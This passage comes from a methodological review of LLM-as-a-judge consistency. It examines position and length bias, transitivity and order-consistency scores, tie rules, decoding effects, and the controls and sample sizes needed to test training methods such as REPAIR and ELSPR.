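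The judge in the last column is slightly better because it makes one real choice, but it scores worse on three of the measures. Both judges score close to the worst possible on structural entropy and s_comm. This artefact probably doesn't explain ELSPR's results, because training on filtered verdicts lowered both structural entropy and the share of answers in cyclic groups, whereas a drift towards always picking the first text would have raised structural entropy.

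A fixed order can inflate accuracy as well. RewardBench, a widely used set of answer pairs, originally put the better answer first every time, so a judge that always answered A would have been right on every pair. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, put the better answer in a random position before testing 21 judges on these pairs. They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

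κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from how often each answer appears in the judge's responses and in the labels. If every label is A and a judge answers A 95% of the time, p_o and p_e are both 95%, so κ is 0.

### Did position bias inflate a published score?

In Liu and colleagues' results, Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model, looks partly like a judge that picks by position. Its transitivity score on summaries, s_tran(5), was 88.3%, but it kept its verdict on only 57.5% of pairs after the two summaries swapped places, and it agreed with people 57.5% of the time.

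Evenly spread noise would not produce this combination. If the model followed one ranking but reversed each verdict with the same probability, and 42.5% of verdicts changed after a swap, only about 18% of sets of five would be free of cycles.

Position bias fits much better. Suppose the quality of the summaries follows a bell curve, and the judge adds the same bonus to whichever summary it sees first. If swapping the order changes 42.5% of verdicts, about 2.2% of triples form cycles. A set of five contains ten triples, so at most 22% of sets contain a cycle, and s_tran(5) is at least 78%.

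This reading is an inference, because Liu and colleagues don't report how often the model chose the first summary. Noise that affected only close pairs would also change many verdicts while creating few cycles. The data may also contain a copying error, because 57.5% appears four times in the model's results, for both human agreement and commutativity, on both summaries and documents.

The calculation also assumes that s_tran used one order per pair. Liu and colleagues collected verdicts in both orders, but if they had drawn an arrow for each verdict, every pair whose verdict changed with the order would have formed a loop of two. Only 0.4% of sets of five would then have been free of loops, given that 57.5% of verdicts stayed the same and assuming the changes were scattered at random.

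With chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning first, Llama-2-7B's transitivity score, s_tran(5), fell from 88.3% to 42.6%, but its agreement with human judgements fell only from 57.5% to 55.0%. Because agreement fell so little, much of the original transitivity probably had little to do with the quality of the summaries.

### Following a rule unrelated to quality

A judge that always prefers the longer text is harder to detect than one that always prefers whichever text comes first, because all three of its scores are 1, and randomizing the order or repeating questions does not lower them.

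This is a problem for tests that grade judges without human labels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* measures verdicts that change after a swap and departures from a ranking that allows ties. The length rule would get the best possible result on both measures.

Detecting a judge that simply chooses the longer text requires information beyond the judge's own verdicts. Researchers can calculate how often this length rule would match the human labels. If people chose the longer text in 60% of pairs, a perfectly consistent judge with 60% agreement may have learned nothing except length. Researchers can then check the judge on only the pairs in which people chose the shorter text, where the rule would always be wrong.

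Norman and colleagues instead calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. On MT-Bench, it was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and they conclude that length bias is now small. These values are surprisingly low, because with 2,391 pairs the correlation would typically differ from zero by about 0.02 by chance, even if length and verdict were unrelated. The judges saw the same pairs, so their errors may be similar, which would make it less surprising that all 21 values are low, but the calculation should still be checked before anyone relies on it. Zheng and colleagues' test is more direct because they padded answers with repeated text, which changes the length without adding anything useful.

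A judge may also use length only when it would otherwise choose at random. This makes it more consistent without making it better at judging quality. A judge that settles close pairs by length can still rank texts better than one that decides close pairs well and distant pairs badly, as Brocai and Becker point out. They simulated judges that all matched the human choice in 60% of comparisons but made their mistakes on different pairs. Rankings became less accurate as more of the mistakes fell on texts far apart in quality.

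A program can remove every cycle from a judge's verdicts after the judge has finished. Gupta and Kumar did this for eight summarisation systems by finding the ranking that disagreed with the fewest verdicts. They used Kendall's τ to measure how closely this ranking and a ranking by win rate each matched human ratings. Compared with the win-rate ranking, τ was 0.07 higher for one judge, 0.07 lower for another and the same for the other two. With eight systems, a difference of 0.07 means that a single pair swapped places.

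### Counting changed verdicts as ties

Many evaluations run each comparison in both orders and record a tie when the verdict changes. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), for example, does this when using GPT-5.1 to compare the answers of different search systems. This rule stops position from deciding the winner, but it can also let position bias affect the transitivity score.

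In Brocai and Becker's test of six judges on school texts, Gemma-3-4B looks either perfectly transitive or by far the least transitive, depending on what counts as a contradiction. It kept only 22% of its verdicts when the two texts swapped places, and whenever a verdict changed, it had picked the first text both times. Yet none of its triples formed a cycle. If two ties and a win also count as a contradiction, 27.2% of its triples were inconsistent, compared with 4.9% to 10.7% for the other five judges.

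Breaking ties can then lower the number of contradictions without improving judgement. Suppose A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. If a program settles both ties by coin flip, a cycle forms only when B beats A and C beats B. This happens one time in four, so coin flips remove three quarters of these contradictions. They also create some new ones, because three texts that all tie with one another become a cycle one time in four. For a judge that answers every question at random, contradictions still fall overall, from 59% of triples to 25%.

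Wang and colleagues settle ties using the judge's probabilities rather than at random. With Llama-3.1-70B as judge, this lowered the rate of transitivity violations from 15.22% to 4.40%. They also report accuracy gains of 1.19 to 6.85 points across models. But their accuracy measure counts a tie as wrong whenever the reference names a winner. If the original method tied on 10% of such pairs, breaking those ties at random would raise its accuracy by five points. The probabilities may well contain useful information, and comparing the method with random tie-breaking would show how much.

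Ties can also exaggerate the difference between two measures of agreement. Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench corresponds to a κ of about 0.48, and attribute the gap to chance agreement. If people and judges chose each of two answers equally often, 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.70. The percentage leaves out pairs that people labelled as ties, while κ seems to include them, which may explain much of the remaining gap.

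A tie can also be the correct judgement. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) studies pairs in which one answer has added citations or other signs of evidence. A tie shows that these additions did not bias the judgement if the answers are otherwise equivalent, but it misses a real difference if one answer is moderately better supported. A method that produces more ties can therefore reduce bias and lose information at the same time, and separating the two effects requires test pairs with known differences.

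### Texts that are easy to tell apart

The choice of texts can change a transitivity score more than training does. Suppose five texts are evenly spaced in quality, and a judge's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows the judge's expected score when only the spacing changes.

| Chance of choosing the better of two neighbouring texts | Expected s_tran(5) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 23% |
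| 80% | 76% |
| 95% | 98.5% |

The judge is equally sensitive to quality in every row. Only the difference in quality between the texts changes, and it is about seven times as large in the last row as in the first. A researcher who tested one judge on the closely spaced texts and another on the widely spaced ones could mistake the effect of this spacing for a very large difference between the judges.

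The effect also appears with real judges, and extra ties between similar answers don't fully explain it. Using no tie band, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on about 2 of 805 instructions (0.25%) for three chatbots far apart in quality, and on about 23 (2.86%) for three that were close.

Order effects can vary just as much between tests. Claude-Haiku-4.5 changed about nine verdicts in ten in the BayesJudge experiment, but when Norman and colleagues tested it on MT-Bench, the rate at which it chose the first answer was only 4.1 percentage points from 50%. The gap in quality may explain some of this difference, but the two studies also used different tasks and prompts. Norman and colleagues also measured net bias, so a judge that favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on others can score close to zero.

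Researchers can show this effect by reporting scores separately for close and distant pairs. Brocai and Becker did this for six judges on two collections of texts, then checked which scores predicted how well each judge's ranking matched the human one. Order consistency on the most distant quarter of pairs correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90, compared with 0.25 for the closest quarter and 0.56 for all pairs. Only the correlation for the most distant quarter was statistically significant, but with 12 data points the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

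The split should be based on human ratings, not the judge's confidence. A judge with a strong position bias can be confident about two equally good texts, so splitting by confidence would put them in the wrong group.

### Taking out the randomness

A language model gives each possible answer a probability. With greedy decoding (temperature zero), the program always takes the most probable next piece of text. At higher temperatures, it draws at random, so the same question can produce different answers.

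Greedy decoding can hide how uncertain a judge is. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. A judge that repeats itself 70% of the time gives its preferred answer about 82% of the time, if every pair is equally uncertain. Suppose its preferred answers fit one ranking and don't depend on the order of the texts. The decoding setting alone then produces these scores:

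| Score | Greedy decoding | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| s_tran(5) | 100% | 34% |
| s_comm | 100% | 70% |

Real judges would probably lose less transitivity than this, because their uncertainty is concentrated on close pairs. Liu and colleagues' procedure doesn't generate an answer, but it works like greedy decoding because it checks only whether a probability is at least one half, so preferences of 51% and 99% give the same arrow.

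If a judge slightly favours the better text, greedy decoding gives more accurate verdicts than sampling because it always takes the most probable answer. But the resulting consistency score doesn't show whether the preference is strong enough to survive a small change in the prompt. Researchers can find out by reporting the answer probabilities, or by sampling several answers and scoring each round separately. A majority vote over many samples would hide how uncertain the judge is.

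Stable answers can also be biased. Norman and colleagues ran every question several times at temperature 0 and measured agreement between the runs on a scale where 1 is perfect. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95, but their rates of choosing the first answer were 19 and 12.5 percentage points from 50%, the two largest biases in the study. A judge that always picked the first answer would score 1 for agreement and have a bias of 50 points.

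More stable answers aren't necessarily more accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama-3-8B gave 97.3% of responses the same score in all three runs, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but Qwen's scores matched human ratings more closely overall. On mathematics, the correlation with human ratings was 0.51 for Qwen and 0.03 for Llama.

### What should researchers report together?

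All three consistency scores belong in the same table, because a change can improve one and worsen another. Xu and colleagues found an example when they asked GPT-4-Turbo to reason before comparing three similar chatbots. The number of instructions on which every verdict stayed the same when the answers swapped places rose from 217 to 301 out of 805. But the number with non-transitive preferences also rose, from 68 to 153.

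Accuracy should appear beside these scores, measured with the better text in each position equally often. Reporting it separately for each order helps, because a judge that always picks the first text is right 100% of the time when the better text comes first and 0% when it comes second, and the 50% average would hide this. The share of pairs the judge gets right in both orders is also useful, but it can't replace average accuracy because it rises when a judge merely becomes more decisive.

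Researchers should also count cycles only among triples whose three verdicts all stayed the same when the responses were swapped. This separates cycles from position bias without turning changed verdicts into ties. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, one of the 217 order-consistent instructions was non-transitive. With reasoning, it was one of 301. Nearly all the violations therefore involved at least one comparison whose verdict depended on order.

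That count is easy to misread because the verdicts that survive a swap are mostly the easy ones, so a low rate of cycles among them is little evidence of consistency on close pairs. If training makes a judge keep its verdict on more of the difficult pairs, it may show more cycles than before because the count now includes harder triples. Comparing the two judges only on triples where both kept every verdict after the swap avoids this problem.

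The number of triples that remain also matters. If Gemma-3-4B's unchanged verdicts had been scattered at random, only about 1% of its triples would have remained. A judge that always picks the first text has no triples left, so this version of its transitivity score can't be calculated.

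## Which controls show that the training data caused the gain?

A judge trained on repaired comparisons could become more consistent for reasons unrelated to the repair, such as having more examples, training for longer or seeing each pair in both orders. The REPAIR and ELSPR experiments each include one control for the amount of data, and the gain in transitivity remained under both controls. Neither experiment separates the effect of removing contradictions from the effects of the methods' other changes to the data.

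### The same amount of data

REPAIR roughly doubled the training set, and this also doubled the length of training, because Liu and colleagues trained every copy for two passes through its data. On a single GPU, their settings imply about 3,700 updates for the perturbed data and 7,700 for the repaired data. To remove this difference, they trained another copy on a random sample of the repaired data that was the same size as the perturbed set.

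| Training data | Examples | s_tran(5) | s_comm | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.7% | 68.2% | 62.9% |
| Perturbed | 14,800 | 92.4% | 79.6% | 71.3% |
| Repaired, cut to size | 14,800 | 96.3% | 88.9% | 69.1% |
| Repaired, full | 30,900 | 97.5% | 89.4% | 70.5% |

Training on the smaller repaired set still gave 3.9 of the 5.1 points gained in transitivity and 9.3 of the 9.8 points gained in order consistency. Extra examples and longer training therefore explain little of either gain. Agreement with people fell by 2.2 points with the smaller set and by 0.8 points with the full one. Liu and colleagues attribute the larger fall to information lost in sampling.

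That explanation is plausible if the 30,900 examples are about 15,450 pairs in both orders. A random sample of 14,800 would then contain only about 11,250 distinct pairs, 24% fewer than the perturbed set. About 3,550 of them would appear in both orders and make up nearly half of the prompts. The control would match the number of prompts but not the number of distinct pairs, and the effect of swapping would remain.

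A better control would show each repaired pair once, in a random order. That set would have no swaps and nearly the same number of prompts and distinct pairs as the perturbed set. If s_comm fell back towards 80%, swapping probably caused most of the gain in order consistency.

Liu and colleagues don't say how many examples are swaps, or how many labels REPAIR kept, reversed, dropped and added. The label counts would be useful because a net increase of 4% in distinct pairs could hide much larger changes. The preprint also has the placeholder "ANONYMOUS" where the link to the code and data should be.

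### Deleting labels at random

ELSPR removes about 20% of the training set. To check whether any deletion of that size would help, Yu and colleagues removed a random 20% of the teacher's verdicts, trained Qwen judges on the rest and tested each judge on new answers to the questions it had trained on.

| Training data | Answers in cyclic groups | Structural entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All verdicts | 59.9% | 0.79 |
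| Random 20% deleted | 60.1% | 0.79 |
| Filtered by ELSPR | 46.7% | 0.70 |

These are averages over five sets of questions. On individual sets, random deletion changed the share of answers in cyclic groups by amounts ranging from a 3.9-point fall to a 6.1-point rise. Filtering lowered the share by 8.8 to 17.2 points, so its smallest effect was larger than any change from random deletion. Yu and colleagues ran the random-deletion control only with Qwen, not with Llama.

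Random deletion shows that it matters which labels are deleted, but not which feature of those labels is responsible. ELSPR also deletes verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, so some of its benefit may come from that rather than from looking for longer cycles.

A stricter control would delete one label at random from every pair whose verdict changed with the order, then delete other labels at random until 20% were gone. A second control would match ELSPR on difficulty by deleting the same number of labels from pairs whose members had similarly close numbers of wins, whether or not those labels conflicted with the ranking. If either control lowered the share to about 47%, a much simpler filter would work about as well.

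### The same condition, two different scores

For the judge trained on perturbed summaries, REPAIR reports an s_comm of 88.4% in the main results but 79.6% in the size-matched experiment. The 8.8-point gap is about three times the 2.8-point gain reported for repaired data in the main results. Liu and colleagues write that they kept all other experimental settings the same, and don't explain the difference.

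The choice of test texts is an unlikely cause, because the untuned model's s_comm differed by only two points between the two experiments. The training probably differed. The researchers may have used a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run), flipped a different 10% of the labels or changed a setting without reporting it. Each experiment trained only one copy of the model per condition, which is too few to tell these explanations apart.

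The discrepancy changes how much of the gain can be attributed to the repair. In the main results, training on perturbed data accounted for 18.2 of the 21 points gained in order consistency. In the second experiment, it accounted for 11.4 of 21.2 points, or just over half. Transitivity differed by only half a point between the two judges trained on perturbed data.

Another mismatch looks like a typing error. Phi-3-mini, without extra training, has an s_comm of 66.9% on the SummEval summaries in one table and 46.9% in another. Each of the other four models that appear in both tables has the same score in both.

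A single digit affects the evidence for the paper's claim that models with higher commutativity gain less when a sorting program averages both orders. Across the five models, the correlation between commutativity and that gain is −0.94 with the lower figure and −0.81 with the higher one. With so few models, only the −0.94 correlation is statistically significant.

### A design that separates the causes

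Liu and colleagues flipped 10% of the original labels but don't report results for a judge trained on the labels before the flips, so we don't know how much harm the flips did. If such a judge also scored about 92% on transitivity, the added contradictions did little damage, and the repaired data must have helped in some other way.

A fuller experiment would start from one untuned model and train a separate copy on each of seven datasets:

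| Training data | Compare with | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Labels with 10% flipped at random | Untuned model | The effect of training on preferences at all |
| Original labels | Flipped labels | The harm done by the flips |
| Every label reversed for 10% of source texts | Flipped labels | The harm done by contradictions rather than mistakes |
| Flipped labels, both orders | Flipped labels | The effect of swapping |
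| Corrected labels, same pairs, both orders | Flipped labels, both orders | The effect of correcting labels |
| Full REPAIR data | Corrected labels, both orders | The effect of changing which pairs are included |
| Longer summary always wins, same pairs, both orders | Corrected labels, both orders | Whether the labels have to be about quality |

Flipping labels at random adds both mistakes and contradictions to the training data. Reversing every label for some of the source texts adds only mistakes, because a preference graph without cycles still has none when all its arrows are reversed. If both datasets contain the same share of wrong labels and produce equally transitive judges, only the mistakes matter, and finding cycles is useful only as a way of finding mistakes.

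That outcome is quite possible. Fine-tuning treats each prompt as a separate example, so it never checks whether three labels are consistent with each other, and each label in both datasets has a 10% chance of being wrong.

REPAIR writes no comparison when two items tie in its ranking, so the corrected labels need a rule for ties. Keeping the existing label for those pairs would leave the set of pairs unchanged. The full REPAIR data would then differ from the corrected set in two ways, because it drops the tied pairs and adds inferred ones. If the full data produced a better judge, training another copy of the model on the corrected set without the tied pairs would show which change had helped.

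The length dataset serves as a placebo. A judge that learned to choose by length would score close to 100% on transitivity and order consistency, so researchers would have to measure agreement with people to see what the repaired labels added.

A second placebo would use consistent labels derived from a random ranking of each text's summaries. These labels contain no rule that could help with a new text. If a judge trained on them became more transitive than one trained on coin-flip labels, that would suggest that training on consistent labels directly makes a judge more consistent. If it didn't, REPAIR's gain would more likely come from cleaner labels making it easier to learn what people prefer.

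Varying the share of flipped labels, for example from 0% to 30%, would also help. If flipped labels make a judge less transitive, its score should fall as the share rises, and the repair should have more room to raise it.

Matching the amount of training is harder when one dataset includes swaps, because showing 14,800 pairs in both orders takes 29,600 prompts. A judge trained on one order could make four passes through its data instead of two, which equalizes the number of updates but gives it more chance to memorize the examples. The swapped dataset could instead contain only 7,400 pairs, but that leaves half of the human labels unused. Labels are often the main expense, so the four-pass comparison is closer to the choice a developer faces. A gain that appeared in both comparisons would be more convincing than a gain in one.

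### How many training runs?

Each dataset needs several training runs with different random seeds. The seed should also determine which labels are flipped, and every dataset in the same round should start from the same flips. Researchers can then compare the judges within each round, so that an unusually harmful set of flips affects every method being compared.

The number of runs needed depends on the score. If the unexplained gap of 8.8 points is ordinary variation between runs, a single run's s_comm has a standard deviation of about 6 points. Detecting a gain of 2.8 points would then take nearly 80 runs per dataset, while detecting a gain of 9.8 points would take about seven. Transitivity seems to vary much less, by about one point, so five runs per dataset should be enough to detect a gain of 3.5 points. These estimates are very rough because each comes from only two runs.

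The experiment would need 35 trained judges, from five runs on each of the seven datasets. This is manageable for models with 8 billion parameters, since Liu and colleagues did all their training on one machine.

### How many source texts?

Running more seeds doesn't help if there are too few test texts. Suppose each text supplies one set of five summaries, and the set either contains a cycle or doesn't. If two judges see separate groups of texts, the number of texts needed in each group is approximately

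n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of sets without a cycle. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 92% and 95.5%, this works out as

n = 7.84 × (0.0736 + 0.0430) / 0.001225 ≈ 750

Liu and colleagues tested on 200 texts. With one set from each text, a comparison of two groups of that size would detect this difference only about 30% of the time. The better judge would have to score about 98% for the comparison to detect a difference reliably.

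Taking more sets from each text helps, but sets from the same text share summaries and aren't independent. If m is the number of sets per text and r is the correlation between them, N texts are worth

N × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent sets. With ten sets from each of 200 texts and a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 sets are worth only about 364. However many sets the researchers took, the total could never exceed 400.

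Giving both judges the same texts, as Liu and colleagues did within each experiment, is a better way to reduce the number of texts needed. Suppose the new judge removes a cycle on 5.5% of texts and introduces one on 2%. The difference is still 3.5 points, but about 480 texts would be enough because texts on which both judges succeed or both fail no longer add noise.

Margins of error should come from resampling whole source texts. A program draws 200 texts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps every verdict from both judges on each text it draws. It recalculates the difference between the judges and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the margin of error. Resampling individual verdicts would make the margin too narrow, because one confusing summary can affect every comparison that includes it.

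Detecting changes in human agreement requires much larger tests. In the size-matched experiment, agreement fell from 71.3% to 69.1%. Detecting a drop of that size would take about 6,800 independent labelled pairs per group, but 200 texts with as many labels each as the training texts would supply only about 1,260. The experiment therefore can't establish whether the drop was real, and it gives only limited support to the claim that REPAIR maintains agreement with people. To support that claim, researchers should decide in advance how large a drop they would accept, then check that the margin of error excludes a larger one.

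### New texts, tasks and wordings

Researchers should separate the training and test texts before they repair any labels. If they run REPAIR first, it could combine "A beats B" from the training set with "B beats C" from the test set and write "A beats C" as a training example, so the judge would learn from a test label. For summaries, Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by training on the dataset's training set and testing on its validation set.

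Liu and colleagues trained some judges on summaries and others on search passages, but tested each judge only on its own task. Testing each judge on the other task would show how widely the gain applies, and would require no new training. If a judge trained on repaired summaries also formed fewer cycles when comparing search passages, it would probably have learned something more general than what makes a good summary.

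Yu and colleagues went further by testing each judge on unfamiliar questions, but these all came from AlpacaEval, and each judge saw the same prompt template in training and testing. A stronger test would include several new wordings of "which is better?" and report the scores for each, to show whether the gain depends on one template.

### Can a cheaper method do the same?

A developer who wants consistent verdicts doesn't have to retrain the judge. TrustJudge, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds up the probabilities of each outcome over both orders and picks the largest total. Suppose a judge gives these answers:

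| Order | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B shown first | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Total | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

The two verdicts conflict, so a program that used only the verdicts would record a tie. TrustJudge picks B because the judge was slightly more confident when it chose B.

With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, this lowered the share of inconsistent sets of five answers from 37.0% to 8.5%. Accuracy rose from 75.7% to 81.7%, although some of that rise may come from having fewer ties. Wang and colleagues also tried choosing the order with the lower perplexity, which means the order whose text the model predicts better. This worked less well for Llama, leaving 16.2% of sets inconsistent.

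These figures can't be compared directly with REPAIR's or ELSPR's, because the answers and the rules for ties were different. A direct comparison would be easy to run, since Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model. Applying TrustJudge to the untuned model on ELSPR's test answers would show how much of the gain from filtering can be had without training. A second test of both methods should count cycles but not ties, because TrustJudge removes most ties automatically.

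A judge can also be asked the same question in several wordings. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) used a related idea to rank 20 chatbots. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote four paraphrases of each of the 80 questions in MT-Bench. A judge then compared all 190 pairs of chatbots on every version of every question, for a total of 76,000 comparisons.

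Each version of a question gives one preference graph. For each of MT-Bench's eight categories, Huang and colleagues kept the 25 of 50 graphs with the fewest cycles of three or four items, not counting cycles made only of ties. They repeatedly drew 20 of these graphs, fitted a Bradley–Terry model and compared the resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena's. The table shows their results converted to Spearman's correlation, where 1 means an identical order.

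| Method | GPT-5 as judge | M-Prometheus-14B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording only | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| All five versions, no filter | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Graphs with the fewest cycles | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Fewest cycles, at most two versions per question | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Filtering improved the average ranking for both judges, even when the filtered and unfiltered methods used the same number of comparisons. But the last row suggests that much of the gain came from dropping whole questions. When the filter could keep at most two versions of any question, GPT-5's gain over no filter disappeared and M-Prometheus's fell by about half.

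One control in this experiment is hard to interpret. To test whether paraphrasing matters, Huang and colleagues replaced it with repeated sampling and selected graphs in the same way. With GPT-5, the correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.85 for the original wording alone. That baseline also had no paraphrases, so leaving them out can't explain the lower correlation, and something else must have differed.

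The published margins of error are also too narrow because they come from redrawing the selected graphs while keeping the same questions. For the original wording, the margins are zero because that method involves no random draw. Each category has only ten questions, so a new set could change the rankings considerably.

Averaging a judge's verdicts over several paraphrases of the same comparison could still be tested as an alternative to training. The test shouldn't discard the graphs with the most cycles and then count the cycles in the rest, because that would guarantee a better score. Every method should rank the same items, and agreement with people should be one of the outcomes measured.

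The untuned judge and each trained judge should go through the same three procedures: asking once, combining the judgements from both orders of the options, and averaging over several wordings. If repaired training data improved the results only when the judge was asked once, its practical benefit would be fewer prompts. If the gain remained under all three, the training would have added something that combining orders and averaging over wordings can't provide.
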